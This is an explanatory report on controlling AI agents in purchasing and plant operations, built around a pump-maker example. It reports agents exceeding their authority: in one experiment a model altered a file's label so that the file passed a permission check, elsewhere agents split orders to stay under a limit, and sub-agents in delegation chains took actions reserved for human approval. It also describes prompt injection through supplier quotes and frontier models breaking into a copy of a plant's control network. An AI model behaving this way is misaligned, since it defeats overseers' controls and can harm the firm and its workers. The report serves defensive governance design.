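*MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how accurate such a model is. It compared DeepSeek V4 Pro's verdicts on complete trajectories with people's. The model found every case in which agents showed sensitive information to the wrong audience, but 22% of its alarms were false. When it looked for agents that had lost sight of a restriction, only 4% of its alarms were false, but it missed 17% of the cases. A reviewer that must decide before an action takes effect would see less of the trajectory and might do worse. Verdicts also vary between models. In *BMMS* (2026), a test of compliance with written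 policies, changing the judging model moved weaker models' scores by 6 to 15 points.

A reviewer also shares some of the agent's weaknesses. Claudius's manager approved most requests for lenient treatment, and two agents running the same model usually failed on the same tasks. If the reviewer reads the supplier's quote, an instruction planted in it may mislead both models. The pump maker can reduce this risk by showing the reviewer only the proposed order and the firm's own records, but the reviewer then can't judge whether the quote justified the order.

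Every review requires another model call, which may take several seconds. The delay hardly matters for an order of seals, but it adds up if the firm reviews every step.

### A policy enforcement point

A policy enforcement point is a separate program that receives the agent's requests to the ERP system, which the agent cannot access directly. The program identifies the agent, looks up the facts needed to apply the rules, and then forwards the request, narrows it, holds it for a person to review or refuses it. It bases this decision on the order and the firm's records, so a persuasive email from a supplier does not affect the outcome.

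*If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) tested a program that also filters what the agent receives. At the pump maker, the program could remove suppliers' bank details before the agent compares their quotes. The owner of the data sets the agent's maximum access, and whoever builds the agent can only reduce it.

In tests with four models and simulated versions of two business systems, protected data leaked or a forbidden action went through in 57.6% of trials with prompting alone and 0.2% with the program. The agents also fulfilled fewer requests with the program, 60.9% instead of 79.1%. But the share of trials that were both useful and free of violations rose by about 22 percentage points, because much of the work agents had completed without the program involved a violation.

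The filter did not prevent every leak. Four answers contained a protected value that the agent had reconstructed without receiving it, and in another trial the number of rows returned revealed hidden information. Millstone and colleagues work for the software company Redpanda, which uses a fuller version of the program. They did not evaluate cumulative limits or lasting human approvals, so their results are better evidence about protecting data than about controlling a series of orders.

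An enforcement point can also fail because it checks the wrong record. *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026) describes experiments in which an agent handling a confidential file could give the work to a specialist inside the firm or to a more attractive one outside. The file could leave the firm only after approval or authorised removal of sensitive content.

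| Control | Violations in 384 trials | Completed within the rules |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46 | 86.5% |
| Short rule in the prompt | 27 | 90.9% |
| Detailed rule in the prompt | 0 | 95.1% |
| Detailed rule plus the file's original permission in the prompt | 7 | 93.5% |
| Program checking the file's current label | 22 | 93.2% |
| Program checking the original restriction | 0 | 95.6% |

All 22 violations under the weaker program happened after an agent's change to the file had made its label permissive. DeepSeek V3.2 accounted for 18 of them, although nobody had told it to look for loopholes. The pump maker would have the same problem if its agent could edit the "approved" field that the enforcement point checks in a supplier's record.

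The detailed prompt did as well as the better program. Agents with that prompt never tried to break the rule, while the program blocked attempts in 51 trials. Even if all 384 trials were independent, the prompt's clean record would only rule out a violation rate above about 0.8%, and a new model could behave differently. The program prevents violations by design, as long as nobody can bypass it or alter the original restriction. After being blocked, agents still finished the job properly in 44 of the 51 trials.

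### Turning written rules into checks

Li and Wang (2026), in *Governance at the Boundary*, store each rule as ordinary text together with a severity and a check that a program can run. A check can require one step before another, restrict choices to a list, test a condition in the records, or forbid an action in certain circumstances. The pump maker could translate three of its rules this way:

| Written rule | What the program does before an order |
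|---|---|
| Orders above 10,000 euros need approval | Calculates the total in euros, including freight, and holds the order if it exceeds 10,000 without a recorded approval |
| Buy only from approved suppliers | Looks up the supplier's number and the part, and refuses pairs that aren't on the list |
| Never buy from sanctioned companies | Compares the supplier and its known owners with the current list, refuses confirmed matches and holds possible ones for a person |

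Even the written spending limit leaves some decisions open, such as whether the total includes tax. The sanctions check is harder because a name can have several spellings. Exact matching misses some sanctioned companies, but looser matching can block innocent suppliers, so the program needs to be able to ask a person.

*BMMS* states, "You cannot enforce what you cannot specify and score," and found that extracting rules from policy documents tends to drop qualifiers. Suppose the pump maker's policy exempts urgent parts for a stopped assembly line from the 10,000-euro limit. If the extracted rule omits that exemption, the check will delay urgent orders above the limit.

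Someone who knows the policy should therefore test the translation with cases on both sides of each boundary. In one of Li and Wang's scenarios, lowering a holding company's stake from 26% to 24% reverses the correct action. Their tests also include cases where raising an alarm is wrong, since otherwise an agent that always raised one would score well. *PROBE* (2026) trains a model to search for violations, because some appear only after a rare combination of requests, records and incomplete confirmations.

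A rule such as "use reasonable judgement" is hard to turn into an automated check because no field in the ERP system records whether a decision was reasonable. The firm can replace parts of the rule with checks, such as requiring three quotes for purchases above 2,000 euros, but an agent could satisfy that check with quotes from three companies with the same owner. A reviewing model might flag the quotes to a buyer as odd, but the buyer would still have to decide whether the purchase was reasonable.

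Other rules are easy to translate, but nobody has done so. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) studies agents whose technical permissions are wider than their written assignments. At the pump maker, one agent might be assigned to buy seals and another to buy castings, while their accounts let both order anything. The firm can add these assignments to the enforcement point, but that won't stop the seal agent from marking all its own orders as urgent and using up a shared budget, because it is allowed to set their priority.

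### Three orders of 8,000 euros

If the agent needs parts worth 24,000 euros and places three orders of 8,000, each order passes the 10,000-euro check, but together they evade the rule. The agent may have split the purchase after the enforcement point refused a single large order, or three production managers may each have asked for 8,000 euros' worth. Checking each order separately can't detect the problem in either case.

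*Securing Agentic AI* (Lotfi, Karim and colleagues, 2026) argues that current controls have a general weakness because they check actions one at a time. In its example, an agent managing a 5G network repeatedly takes a little capacity from the public-safety service. Every change passes its own check, yet the service eventually misses its required recovery time. The paper calls for "trajectory assurance", which means checking the whole sequence of actions against the rules.

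For purchasing, the enforcement point has to remember earlier orders. It can release a new order of value x without approval only if

$$x + \sum_{i \in R} x_i \le 10{,}000$$

where R is the set of unapproved orders for the same need in, say, the past 30 days. The first order brings the total to 8,000 euros and passes. The second would bring it to 16,000, so the program holds it for a buyer. A daily cap would miss the split if the agent placed one order a day.

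The hard part is defining "the same need". If the program groups orders by supplier, the agent can still split a purchase among three suppliers. If it groups them by part, three parts for one machine count separately. If it counts everything the agent buys, it will start holding routine orders early in the week. *Anchor* includes two simple versions of this check. An agent may place only one order per supplier and product, and its total purchases from each supplier must stay within that supplier's maximum. The pump maker could also group orders by the production request that led to them, as long as the agent can't create or edit those requests.

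The check can also fail if the agent sends all three orders at once, because three copies of it may each read a previous total of zero. The program must reserve the money for one order before it checks the next.

Agents that write programs create another gap because, according to *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026), a control that treats a generated script as a single step can't detect violations inside it. One script could place all three orders. The company therefore needs an enforcement point in front of the ERP system, where each order arrives separately, as well as one in front of the tool that runs scripts.

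Lotfi and colleagues say that some existing tools can enforce handwritten rules about sequences. They know of none that derives such rules from governing standards and applies them across several agents, and they doubt that models can translate a standard completely and faithfully. The pump maker can manage with a few handwritten rules about splitting, but a firm with hundreds of pages of policy can't be sure its rules cover every harmful sequence.

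### How often agents finish the job within the rules

Some recent tests examine the full sequence of an agent's actions, because the final result can hide earlier violations. *BizAgentBench* (Zhao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds workflows from a payments company as 50 tasks, with 789 documents (some outdated or contradictory) and 601 business tools. In one example, an account holds 60 dollars and must never fall below 20. An agent that pays a 60-dollar bill from it breaks the rule immediately, even if a refund later restores the balance.

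| Model | Reached the goal | Reached the goal within the rules | Broke a rule along the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 64.0% | 64.0% | 4.0% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 64.7% | 61.3% | 5.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 46.7% | 43.3% | 9.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 42.0% | 32.7% | 28.0% |

The leading models failed mostly because they didn't finish the task, not because they broke rules. Opus 5 had one attempt at each task, so its small lead over GPT-6 Sol is weak evidence that it is better. GPT-6 Sol had three attempts at each task and succeeded in all three on only 40% of tasks.

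In 14 of its 150 runs, Qwen reached the goal but broke a rule. In eight of those 14, it tried to act before it had approval, and the system blocked it. The test counts such attempts as failures, but they would have done no harm at a firm with the same control.

Information from the customer helped DeepSeek more than better access to the rules. Giving it the applicable documents raised its success rate from 43.3% to 50.0%. Telling it at the start everything the customer knew raised the rate to 70.0%. A purchasing agent could similarly fail if it doesn't ask whether an order is urgent or who has approved it.

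*CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a test of agents in customer-management software, reports forbidden actions and unwanted changes to records separately from completed tasks. This is more useful to a firm than a combined score, in which speed could offset a sanctions violation.

### Combining rules so that authority only narrows

The pump maker may have company-wide rules, purchasing rules and settings for each agent, and these can conflict. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to combine them. Its authors work at Volkswagen Digital Services and Scania.

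The firm first compiles its standards and known threats into predicates, which are conditions that a program can evaluate as true or false. For the threat that an agent might run malicious code, the result could be a list of permitted commands, an isolated environment, a minimum security level and a list of facts to log. The program then combines the rules from different levels part by part:

| Part | Company rules | Agent's settings | Combined |
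|---|---|---|---|
| Security level (p) | Medium | High | High |
| Tools (T) | Stock, quotes, orders, payments | Stock, quotes, orders, email | Stock, quotes, orders |
| Data (Θ) | All supplier records | Records of seal suppliers | Records of seal suppliers |
| Budget (B) | 10,000 euros | 5,000 euros | 5,000 euros |
| Human approval (h) | Not required | Required | Required |
| Facts to log (E) | Order, cost | Order, quotes | Order, cost, quotes |

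In symbols, the combined tools, budget and facts to log are

$$T = T_{\text{firm}} \cap T_{\text{agent}}, \qquad B = \min(B_{\text{firm}}, B_{\text{agent}}), \qquad E = E_{\text{firm}} \cup E_{\text{agent}}$$

where ∩ keeps only what both lists contain and ∪ keeps what either contains. Data works like tools, the stricter security level wins, and a person must approve if either set of rules requires it. The full scheme also has a rule, which the table leaves out, about when an agent must save a usable result before it spends more. There too the stricter version wins.

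Tripathi and colleagues prove that the combination is never looser than either set of rules, since it allows only the tools on both lists and takes the smaller budget. They also prove that every restriction in the combination is required by at least one of the sets. The program can combine the rules in any order and get the same result.

These guarantees assume that the program has the right facts and that the agent can't go around it. If c is the true situation and ĉ is what the program's records show, then

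$$P(\text{unsafe action allowed}) \le P(\hat{c} \ne c) + P(\text{unsafe action allowed} \mid \hat{c} = c)$$

The proofs help only with the last term. If someone has listed a sanctioned company as an approved supplier, the program will combine its rules correctly and still allow the order. It also can't enforce a rule that nobody wrote, so if the firm encodes the 10,000-euro limit only as a threshold for each order, the three orders of 8,000 euros still pass.

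The researchers compared their system with a simpler one that checked only users' roles and lists of permitted tools. The test contained 1,936 actions in 612 trajectories.

| | Roles and tool lists | Policy algebra |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-breaking actions stopped, held or redirected | 67.1% | 94.8% |
| Legitimate actions stopped, held or redirected | 2.1% | 4.2% |
| Tasks completed | 90.7% | 86.9% |
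| Median delay per checked action | 38 ms | 71 ms |

The delay is negligible for purchasing. The extra refusals matter more, especially for long tasks. The test averaged about three actions per trajectory, but if an order needed 20 checked actions and wrong interventions were independent, about 58% of legitimate orders would have at least one.

The system still let 44 of the 842 rule-breaking actions through without restriction, which Tripathi and colleagues attribute to bad information, such as mislabelled documents and outdated records. They designed the test around their own rules, so it measures how well the system follows its design rather than how it would handle a firm's real purchases.

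Adding rules can increase refusals. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* combines rules that each assign an action a probability of violation. If ten rules each assign 5%, the combined probability is 1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 40%. A firm might then block an action that isn't risky under any single rule, and the paper notes that tools for managing interactions between rules don't yet exist.

### Limits that get lost in delegation

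An agent may pass parts of a task to sub-agents. Under the policy algebra, a sub-agent gets the stricter of the two agents' security levels, only the tools that both have, and no more than the remaining budget. The budget limit isn't enough by itself, because an agent with 10,000 euros left could start three sub-agents, each with a limit of 10,000, and together they could place the three orders of 8,000. Tripathi and colleagues therefore also require that the amounts reserved for the parent and all its sub-agents add up to no more than the remaining budget. *AESP* (2026), a proposed payment protocol for agents, likewise deducts every sub-agent's spending from its parent's budget.

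Under the rule for tools, if the pump maker's planning agent can't place orders, a purchasing agent working for it can't either, because they have no ordering tool in common. To change that, the firm would have to give the planner a power it doesn't need, which goes against least privilege. It would be better to record separately that the planner may request orders but not place them. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) describes delegation with such conditions, as well as time limits, a maximum number of handovers, and approval by several people.

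Xu and colleagues measured what happens without such controls. They gave agents 600 ordinary office tasks in which the user reserved some actions for later approval. For example, an agent might have to prepare a batch of payments but not send it. Nobody attacked the agents. A single agent took a reserved action in 0.4% of tasks on average. In hierarchies, where supervising agents divide the work among others, the rate rose with the number of levels:

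| Levels of supervision | Tasks with an unauthorised action | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 93.9% |
| 2 | 11.7% | 98.1% |
| 3 | 19.8% | 98.6% |

The third level of hierarchy added almost no completed tasks but many more violations. Deeper hierarchies also had more agents and handovers, so depth may not be the only cause. But the number of agents alone doesn't explain the violations, because eight agents working as equals rarely broke a rule.

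More than 70% of lost restrictions disappeared at the first handover, when the lead agent restated the task. How much harm followed depended on the model at the end of the chain. With GPT-5.6 Sol in every role, agents took reserved actions in at most 1.5% of tasks. When Sol led and the cheaper GPT-5.4 Nano did the work, the rate reached 39.5% in a three-level chain. Using cheaper models for routine steps is an obvious way to save money, but a firm that tests only the lead model would miss this increase in reserved actions.

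Handovers can lose facts as well as restrictions. Li and Wang had agents carry out customer checks at a simulated bank. When a coordinating agent used sub-agents running an older model, Qwen2.5-32B, 85% of the relevant facts the sub-agents had found were missing from a later handover, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1 mini. Some of the missing facts were warning signs, and others would have cleared innocent customers. In *Beyond Single-Agent Alignment* (2026), each agent knew only its own department's policy, and violation rates ranged from 13.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 97.5% for GPT-5.4-mini.

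In one of two remedies that Xu and colleagues tried, agents passed a set of permissions down the chain and could narrow it at each handover but never widen it. This eliminated unauthorised actions, but the agents narrowed the permissions so much that the system blocked up to 54.5% of required calls, and completion fell by as much as 36.3 points. Ensuring that authority can only narrow is therefore not enough, because the agent that narrows it may not know what the next agent will need.

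The other remedy derived the permissions once from the user's original request, kept them outside the chain, and checked every action against them. It reduced unauthorised actions for every combination of models, blocked at most 3.5% of required calls, and lowered completion by 1.6 points on average. Some violations remained, partly because the test automatically approved every action that the system held for confirmation.

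The pump maker's enforcement point must be able to match each order to the original request, even if the request has passed through several agents. In *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out that the existing standard for access tokens can record who acted at each handover but not which limits applied. Their draft would add the limits to the token. Until such a standard exists, the pump maker can number every purchase request and store the number with the approved quantity and budget. If a sub-agent then orders 800 seals under a request for 200, the enforcement point can refuse the order regardless of what the other agents told it.

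## What changes when an agent can reach physical equipment?

The pump maker can refuse an order for 800 seals in time because the order is only a record until the supplier acts on it, but a valve starts to move as soon as the command arrives. Suppose the firm gives a second agent control of its test bench, where every finished pump pushes water through a loop of pipes before delivery. The agent sets the pump's speed and the position of a valve to reach the test pressure. If it sets them wrongly, a pipe may burst next to a technician, and rolling back the settings would not undo that.

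### How a plant differs from an office

Failures in operational technology can injure people and interrupt essential services. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* that within six months attackers disrupted water and wastewater utilities in at least seven US states, causing flooding and loss of pressure, and forced a British gas-turbine plant offline for four days.

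Physical equipment also limits how long an agent can take to respond. If the pressure on the test bench can rise by 2 bar a second and a language model takes five seconds to answer, the pressure may rise by 10 bar before the agent reacts. The agent can still choose the target pressure for each test, but an ordinary controller next to the bench has to keep the pump at that pressure.

Plant equipment often stays in use for decades. A firm may be unable to update an old controller because its maker no longer supports it or the update would stop production. In a survey for TXOne's *Annual OT/ICS Cybersecurity Report*, 90% of organisations updated their systems frequently, but only 24% covered more than 90% of their equipment. TXOne sells OT security, so it benefits from such figures. In another survey, 68% of leaders in critical infrastructure could not see every device connected to their networks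 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Even with OT network visibility, critical infrastructure operators struggle with legacy equipment*).

Old controllers make an agent's permissions harder to enforce. The ERP system checks whether the purchasing agent's account is allowed to buy, but many old controllers execute any correctly formatted command, whoever sent it. The pump maker therefore has to check the agent's permissions before a command gets to the controller and make sure the agent can't reach the controller by another route.

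Plant operators usually rank availability above confidentiality. An IT department can disconnect a laptop it suspects is infected, but disconnecting the controller of a cooling pump could do more harm than the infection. *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) points out that industrial systems can be so sensitive to unexpected traffic and commands that even a failed attack may disrupt them. A non-malicious agent that keeps repeating a request could presumably disrupt them too, although most office software would handle the repeated requests.

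### What the 2025 principles recommend

The December 2025 principles from CISA and its partners list ten risks of AI in OT. Some, such as prompt injection and poor data, also affect purchasing. The table shows five that matter more in a plant, with illustrative examples from the test bench.

| Risk | Consequence, according to CISA | On the test bench |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms | Needless downtime, and distracted operators who make further errors | The agent stops good tests, and technicians learn to ignore it |
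| Drift | Accuracy falls when the production process changes | The agent misjudges a new pump model |
| Dependence | Operators miss what the AI misses, and lose manual skills | Nobody remembers how to set the valve by hand |
| Lack of explainability | Slower recovery and harder troubleshooting | Engineers can't tell why the agent raised the speed |
| Centralised data | Attackers can plan a more targeted attack | One database holds the pressure limits of every pump |

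CISA's firmest position on language models is that they "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, because they may be unreliable and can invent plausible data. Under this rule, an agent should not decide at what pressure the bench shuts down, but it can decide which pump to test next. The rule is harder to apply when the agent only gives advice. If it tells a technician that an alarm is false, it may in effect have made the safety decision, even though the technician is formally responsible for it.

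CISA also advises firms to ask whether an established technology would do the job. On the test bench it mostly would, since ordinary controllers have long held pressures steady. An agent would be more useful for interpreting a strange result, for instance by comparing it with maintenance notes from similar pumps.

For that work the agent only needs data. CISA recommends that plants push data out to AI systems instead of giving them lasting access to the OT network, and that transfers to business networks be one-way. The bench could send its readings every minute over a one-way link to a separate server, where the agent would read them. An attacker who took over the agent could not use that link to reach the bench.

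A one-way link prevents the agent from changing a setting. The simplest solution is for a technician to read the agent's suggestion and enter it by hand. If the firm wants the agent to send settings itself, it has to open a return path, and it should strictly limit what that path accepts. For example, software on the plant side could accept one number between 0 and 13 bar and discard everything else. A planted instruction could still cause a wrong test pressure, but it could not load a new program into the controller.

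Where AI does take part in control, CISA's advice on oversight and failure includes these measures:

- Limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice them.
- Set thresholds of performance and safety below which the plant returns to ordinary automation or manual operation.
- Add the AI's possible failures, and ways to bypass or replace it, to existing safety procedures.
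- Log the AI's actions under an identity of its own, so that investigators can tell them from those of people and other machines.
- Test on separate equipment before connecting the AI to the real plant.

These measures are sensible but general. For example, they don't specify how reliable the pump maker's shutdown system has to be, which the older discipline of functional safety does.

### Functional safety and integrity levels

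IEC 61508 is the main international standard for functional safety in electronic control systems. Engineers applying it start from a hazard, such as a burst pipe, and work out how much a protective function has to reduce the risk. On the bench, the protective function is a pressure switch that cuts the power to the pump. The standard expresses the required performance as one of four safety integrity levels (SILs). It uses one scale for functions that have to act at most once a year and another for those that act more often or continuously.

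| Level | Chance of failure each time the function has to act (once a year or less) | Dangerous failures per hour (more frequent or continuous use) |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

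Suppose the bench would reach a dangerous pressure once every two years without the switch, and the pump maker will tolerate one burst pipe every 500 years. The switch may then fail at most once in 250 times that it has to act (0.4%), which falls within SIL 2.

An agent can make bursts more frequent without touching the switch. If its mistakes raise the frequency of dangerous pressures from once every two years to once a year, the same switch allows a burst every 250 years instead of every 500, as the firm wanted. Therefore, before connecting the agent, engineers need to estimate how often it will cause the switch to act.

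An agent would be hard to justify as the protective function itself. The figures in the table come from hardware failure rates, which engineers can measure for each component. Software mistakes are present from the start and appear under particular conditions, so IEC 61508 prescribes methods of design, review and testing that get stricter with each level. Engineers can't review a language model with billions of parameters line by line. The 2010 edition of the standard also advises against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above.

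Testing can't supply the missing evidence. By the 3/p rule, showing even SIL 1 for continuous use would take about 300,000 hours without a dangerous failure. That is 34 years on one test bench, and the firm would have to start again with each new model. The firm would lack this evidence even for a much better model, so CISA's position on safety decisions doesn't depend on how often today's models hallucinate.

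ISO and IEC published a technical report on AI and functional safety, TR 5469, in 2024. It distinguishes AI that existing safety standards can cover, AI that needs additional measures, and AI for which no adequate measures are known. The report sets no requirements, but ISO and IEC have since worked on a technical specification, TS 22440, that is meant to include some. CISA noted in December 2025 that international AI standards were still largely designed for ordinary IT, and that AI systems may not meet critical infrastructure safety standards.

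Security has its own series of standards, IEC 62443. It divides a plant into zones with controlled connections between them and defines four security levels by the threat each should withstand, from accidental misuse to attack by a well-funded specialist. Its core technical requirements date from the 2010s, before language-model agents existed. A plant can still apply them to an agent as it would to other software, by giving the agent an identity, limited rights and a place in a zone.

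Safety levels and security levels are easy to confuse. A pressure switch could meet SIL 3 and still have a default password that lets anyone on the network disable it. The pump maker should keep the bench's switch off the network entirely and give it its own sensor and wiring.

### Runtime assurance

The switch is a last resort, and the pump maker would prefer the agent not to trigger it. Runtime assurance lets an unverified controller operate a machine within limits that simpler, verified software enforces. Engineers have used the idea since the 1990s, when Lui Sha and colleagues developed a version called the Simplex architecture. On the test bench it would work like this:

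1. The agent proposes a pump speed or a valve position.
2. A monitor, which is small enough for engineers to verify, checks whether a backup controller could still keep the pressure within the limit if the agent did the worst possible thing until the next check.
3. If it could, the agent's setting takes effect. Otherwise the backup takes over, slows the pump and opens a relief valve.
4. The agent regains control once the pressure has fallen well below the limit and a technician has reset the system.

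The monitor's check is a short formula. Let p be the measured pressure, e the largest error of the sensor, r the fastest rate at which the pressure can rise, Δ the time between checks, d the time the backup needs to take effect, and p<sub>max</sub> the limit. The agent may stay in control only if

$$p + e + r(\Delta + d) \le p_{\max}$$

Suppose the pipes can take 16 bar, the sensor is accurate to within 0.5 bar, the pressure rises by at most 2 bar a second, the monitor checks every 0.1 seconds, and the relief valve takes 0.9 seconds to open. The agent's control then ends when the reading exceeds 16 − 0.5 − 2 × (0.1 + 0.9) = 13.5 bar.

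If those numbers are right, the pressure stays within 16 bar whatever the agent does, even if it hallucinates or follows an attacker's instructions. The engineers have to verify only the monitor, the backup and the switch between them. The 10,000-euro limit in the ERP system has the same advantage, but the limit on the bench takes more work because pressure keeps changing after a command.

Because of this margin, the bench can no longer test a pump at 14 bar under the agent's control, although its pipes could withstand that pressure. A relief valve that opened in 0.4 seconds would raise the threshold to 14.5 bar, so better backup equipment gives the agent more freedom.

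The guarantee fails if the backup acts too late. Suppose the relief valve has corroded and now takes two seconds to open. The reading is 13.5 bar when the true pressure is 14, and the agent speeds up the pump just after a check. The pressure can then reach 14 + 2 × (0.1 + 2) = 18.2 bar. The pump maker therefore has to test the valve regularly and block the agent's access if it opens too slowly.

It also fails if the engineers have misunderstood the machine. The formula assumes that pressure rises by at most 2 bar a second, which may be true when the agent changes the pump's speed. But if the agent slams the valve shut, the moving water stops suddenly and sends a pressure wave through the pipe. For water moving at 1 metre a second in a steel pipe, where the wave travels at roughly 1,200 metres a second, the jump is about

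$$\Delta p = \rho c\, \Delta v \approx 1{,}000 \times 1{,}200 \times 1 = 1.2 \text{ million pascals} = 12 \text{ bar}$$

where ρ is the density of water, c the speed of the wave and Δv the change in the water's speed. A bench at 10 bar would reach 22 bar within milliseconds, before the monitor's next check. To prevent this, the monitor also has to limit how fast the agent can close the valve.

Water in a pipe is well understood, so a competent engineer would foresee this. A chemical reactor whose raw materials vary is harder to predict, because engineers may not know exactly which combinations of temperature and concentration lead to a runaway reaction. The monitor can protect only a safe region that someone has mapped. If engineers know only a small part of that region, they can confine the agent to that part, provided the reactor can still do useful work there.

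Some plants have no simple safe state. Stopping the cooling pump of a hot reactor, unlike stopping a pump on a test bench, may cause the accident the stop was meant to prevent. If the monitor relies on the same sensor as the agent and that sensor gets stuck at 10 bar, the monitor will approve every action.

The monitor can also miss damage that builds up over many actions, each of them within limits. An agent could keep the pressure in range but wear out the seals in a week by starting and stopping the pump every minute. The monitor therefore needs a limit on starts per hour as well, and the firm should keep the separate pressure switch in case the monitor fails.

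### AI in working plants

Most industrial agents do not yet need such a monitor. According to the IEEE Computer Society, most deployments are in the earliest phase, in which agents watch equipment and alert people. In its example, an agent finds that a machine's failures depend on cycles run rather than time passed. That finding could improve the maintenance schedule without the agent changing anything.

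A different kind of AI has controlled equipment at a chemical plant for years. In 2022 Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of control systems, and the chemical company JSR announced that an AI had run a distillation column for 35 days without human intervention. The AI adjusted valves that experienced staff had operated by hand because conventional automatic control couldn't handle them. The plant's later owner, ENEOS Materials, adopted the system for regular use in 2023.

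This is good evidence that AI can control a demanding process, but it is little evidence about language models. Yokogawa's system had learned one task by reinforcement learning, using a fixed set of measurements to choose valve settings. It read no emails or supplier documents, so nobody could have hidden an instruction in one. The companies also reported the results themselves. A manufacturer that wants AI to run a process should consider a specialised controller like this before a language model.

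### Should software restart a live process?

Restarting a suspect machine in a plant may remove an intruder, but it also interrupts production, a trade-off that a security agent in an office rarely faces. *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems* (Le and Stadler, 2026) describes a program that uses reinforcement learning to learn when to restart a machine. The program contains no language model.

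Researchers at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm built a software replica of a small plant with two water tanks, two controllers and three supervisory computers. An attacker who already has access to the business network tries to find a supervisory computer, break into it, learn how it controls the tanks, and tamper with them. The defending agent sees only six counts of network traffic every 30 seconds, and these include the plant's normal traffic. Each time, it chooses to do nothing, reset one computer, reset one tank's process, or reset everything. A reset reboots the equipment and changes its password and network address.

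Le and Stadler gave each outcome a cost per 30-second period:

| Event | Cost |
|---|---|
| Attacker has broken into a supervisory computer | 1.5 |
| Attacker has also learned how it controls the tanks | 3.5 |
| Attacker has corrupted a tank's process | 10 |
| Defender resets one computer | 2 |
| Defender resets one tank's process | 3 |
| Defender resets everything | 12 |

The researchers could not attack a real plant thousands of times, so they spent 14 days recording 40,000 periods on a replica and trained the agent in a faster simulation based on the recordings. This was still too little data for a complete model. Measuring the traffic for every combination of the plant's condition and the defender's actions would have taken about 100 million periods, or roughly 95 years, so the researchers assumed that the traffic depended only on what the attacker was doing.

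The best version of the agent keeps 500 guesses about how far the attacker has got and updates them after each period. Against three types of attacker on the replica, it did nearly as well as a version that could see everything. In the simulation, it also beat a simple rule that resets equipment when the expected damage exceeds a threshold. A less sophisticated version tended to do worse when given four periods of traffic instead of one.

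Pogorelec (2026) points out in *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure* that the agent's guesses rely on a model of how the attacker behaves. A real intruder may behave differently. Le and Stadler did not test whether the agent can handle other plants or kinds of attack.

Deciding how heavily to penalize a reset is an even bigger difficulty. With a penalty of 3 for resetting a tank and 10 for each period of tampering, a reset lowers the expected total penalty within one period if the chance of tampering is above 30%. If interrupting the process warranted a penalty of 30, a reset would not lower the total within one period even if tampering were certain. For a tank of water, 3 may be reasonable. For a reactor that must not lose cooling, no single number is adequate, because some resets should never happen. Le and Stadler acknowledge that they have not yet considered operational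 safety, which would restrict what the agent may do, and they plan to include it in tests with an industrial partner.

Until then, a plant can use half of the method. Pogorelec suggests a screen that shows operators the probability that an attacker has broken into each computer. The operators know what the process is doing at that moment, so they can decide whether to restart a computer.

### When the attacker is an AI agent

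People may have little time to decide how to respond when an agent can reach physical equipment. In 2026 the consulting firm Booz Allen let frontier AI models attack an isolated copy of a manufacturing plant in its laboratory, with hundreds of devices and real controllers. Pogorelec reported in October that the models achieved all eight objectives, though they were given little information about the network. The last objective was to take control of a robotic arm and move it. In one run, a model got from the edge of the network into the control zone in just over 16 minutes. The rules required it to wait for human approval before taking any physical action, which a real attacker would not do.

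Firewalls, network segmentation and other standard defences slowed the models down or raised alarms, but the models often found a way around them. They mostly exploited well-known weaknesses that a skilled engineer could also have used. The main change was speed, since such work used to take several specialists days. Booz Allen has a commercial interest in the result because it sells security services, and the laboratory copy lacked the staff who might notice something odd in a working plant. Still, the result fits tests by the security company Frenos, which Sabin describes. Three of the ten models tested produced workable plans for attacking industrial systems in about 90% of attempts, while three others that Frenos considered frontier models managed only 18% to 32%. The Frenos tests covered only planning.

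These results strengthen the case for a one-way link between the plant and its agents. In one of Booz Allen's tests, a single compromised system already had trusted connections to fourteen devices. An intruder who compromised an agent with permanent access to every machine in a plant could reach all of them in the same way. Because 16 minutes is too short to rely on somebody noticing, limits such as the pressure switch have to work without anyone's attention.

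### Running the plant by hand

CISA's advice to fall back on manual operation works only if people can still run the plant by hand, which many firms can't do for long. *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026) reports on a 2026 survey of industrial security by the SANS Institute, a training organisation, in which only 15% of respondents said they could run their plants by hand for more than 48 hours. Even that figure may be too high, because security chiefs were more confident than the engineers who would have to do the work.

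Two days is often too short to contain an incident. The SANS Institute's 2025 survey found that firms contained 60% of incidents within 48 hours, but that 19% took more than a month to deal with. *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that a third of organisations with industrial systems had an incident in the 2026 survey, up from just over a fifth the year before. Most of these incidents probably had nothing to do with AI agents, but a plant that has handed its routine decisions to an agent would need the same manual skills if the agent failed.

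*The Missing Pillar of AI Security* (2026), from the OT Cyber Coalition, an industry group, argues that the ability to keep operating during a disruption should be a central aim of US policy on AI security. A single firm can check its own ability fairly cheaply. The pump maker could switch off the test-bench agent for two days every quarter and count how many pumps the technicians test. If they manage 20 a day instead of the usual 60, the firm knows how quickly a backlog would build up and can train more people before the agent fails unexpectedly.

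## How much should an agent do alone, and can people check it?

Switching the test-bench agent off for two days shows whether the technicians can still do its work. While its agents are running, the pump maker also has to decide what they may do without approval, and find out whether the people assigned to check them can do so.

### Four degrees of autonomy

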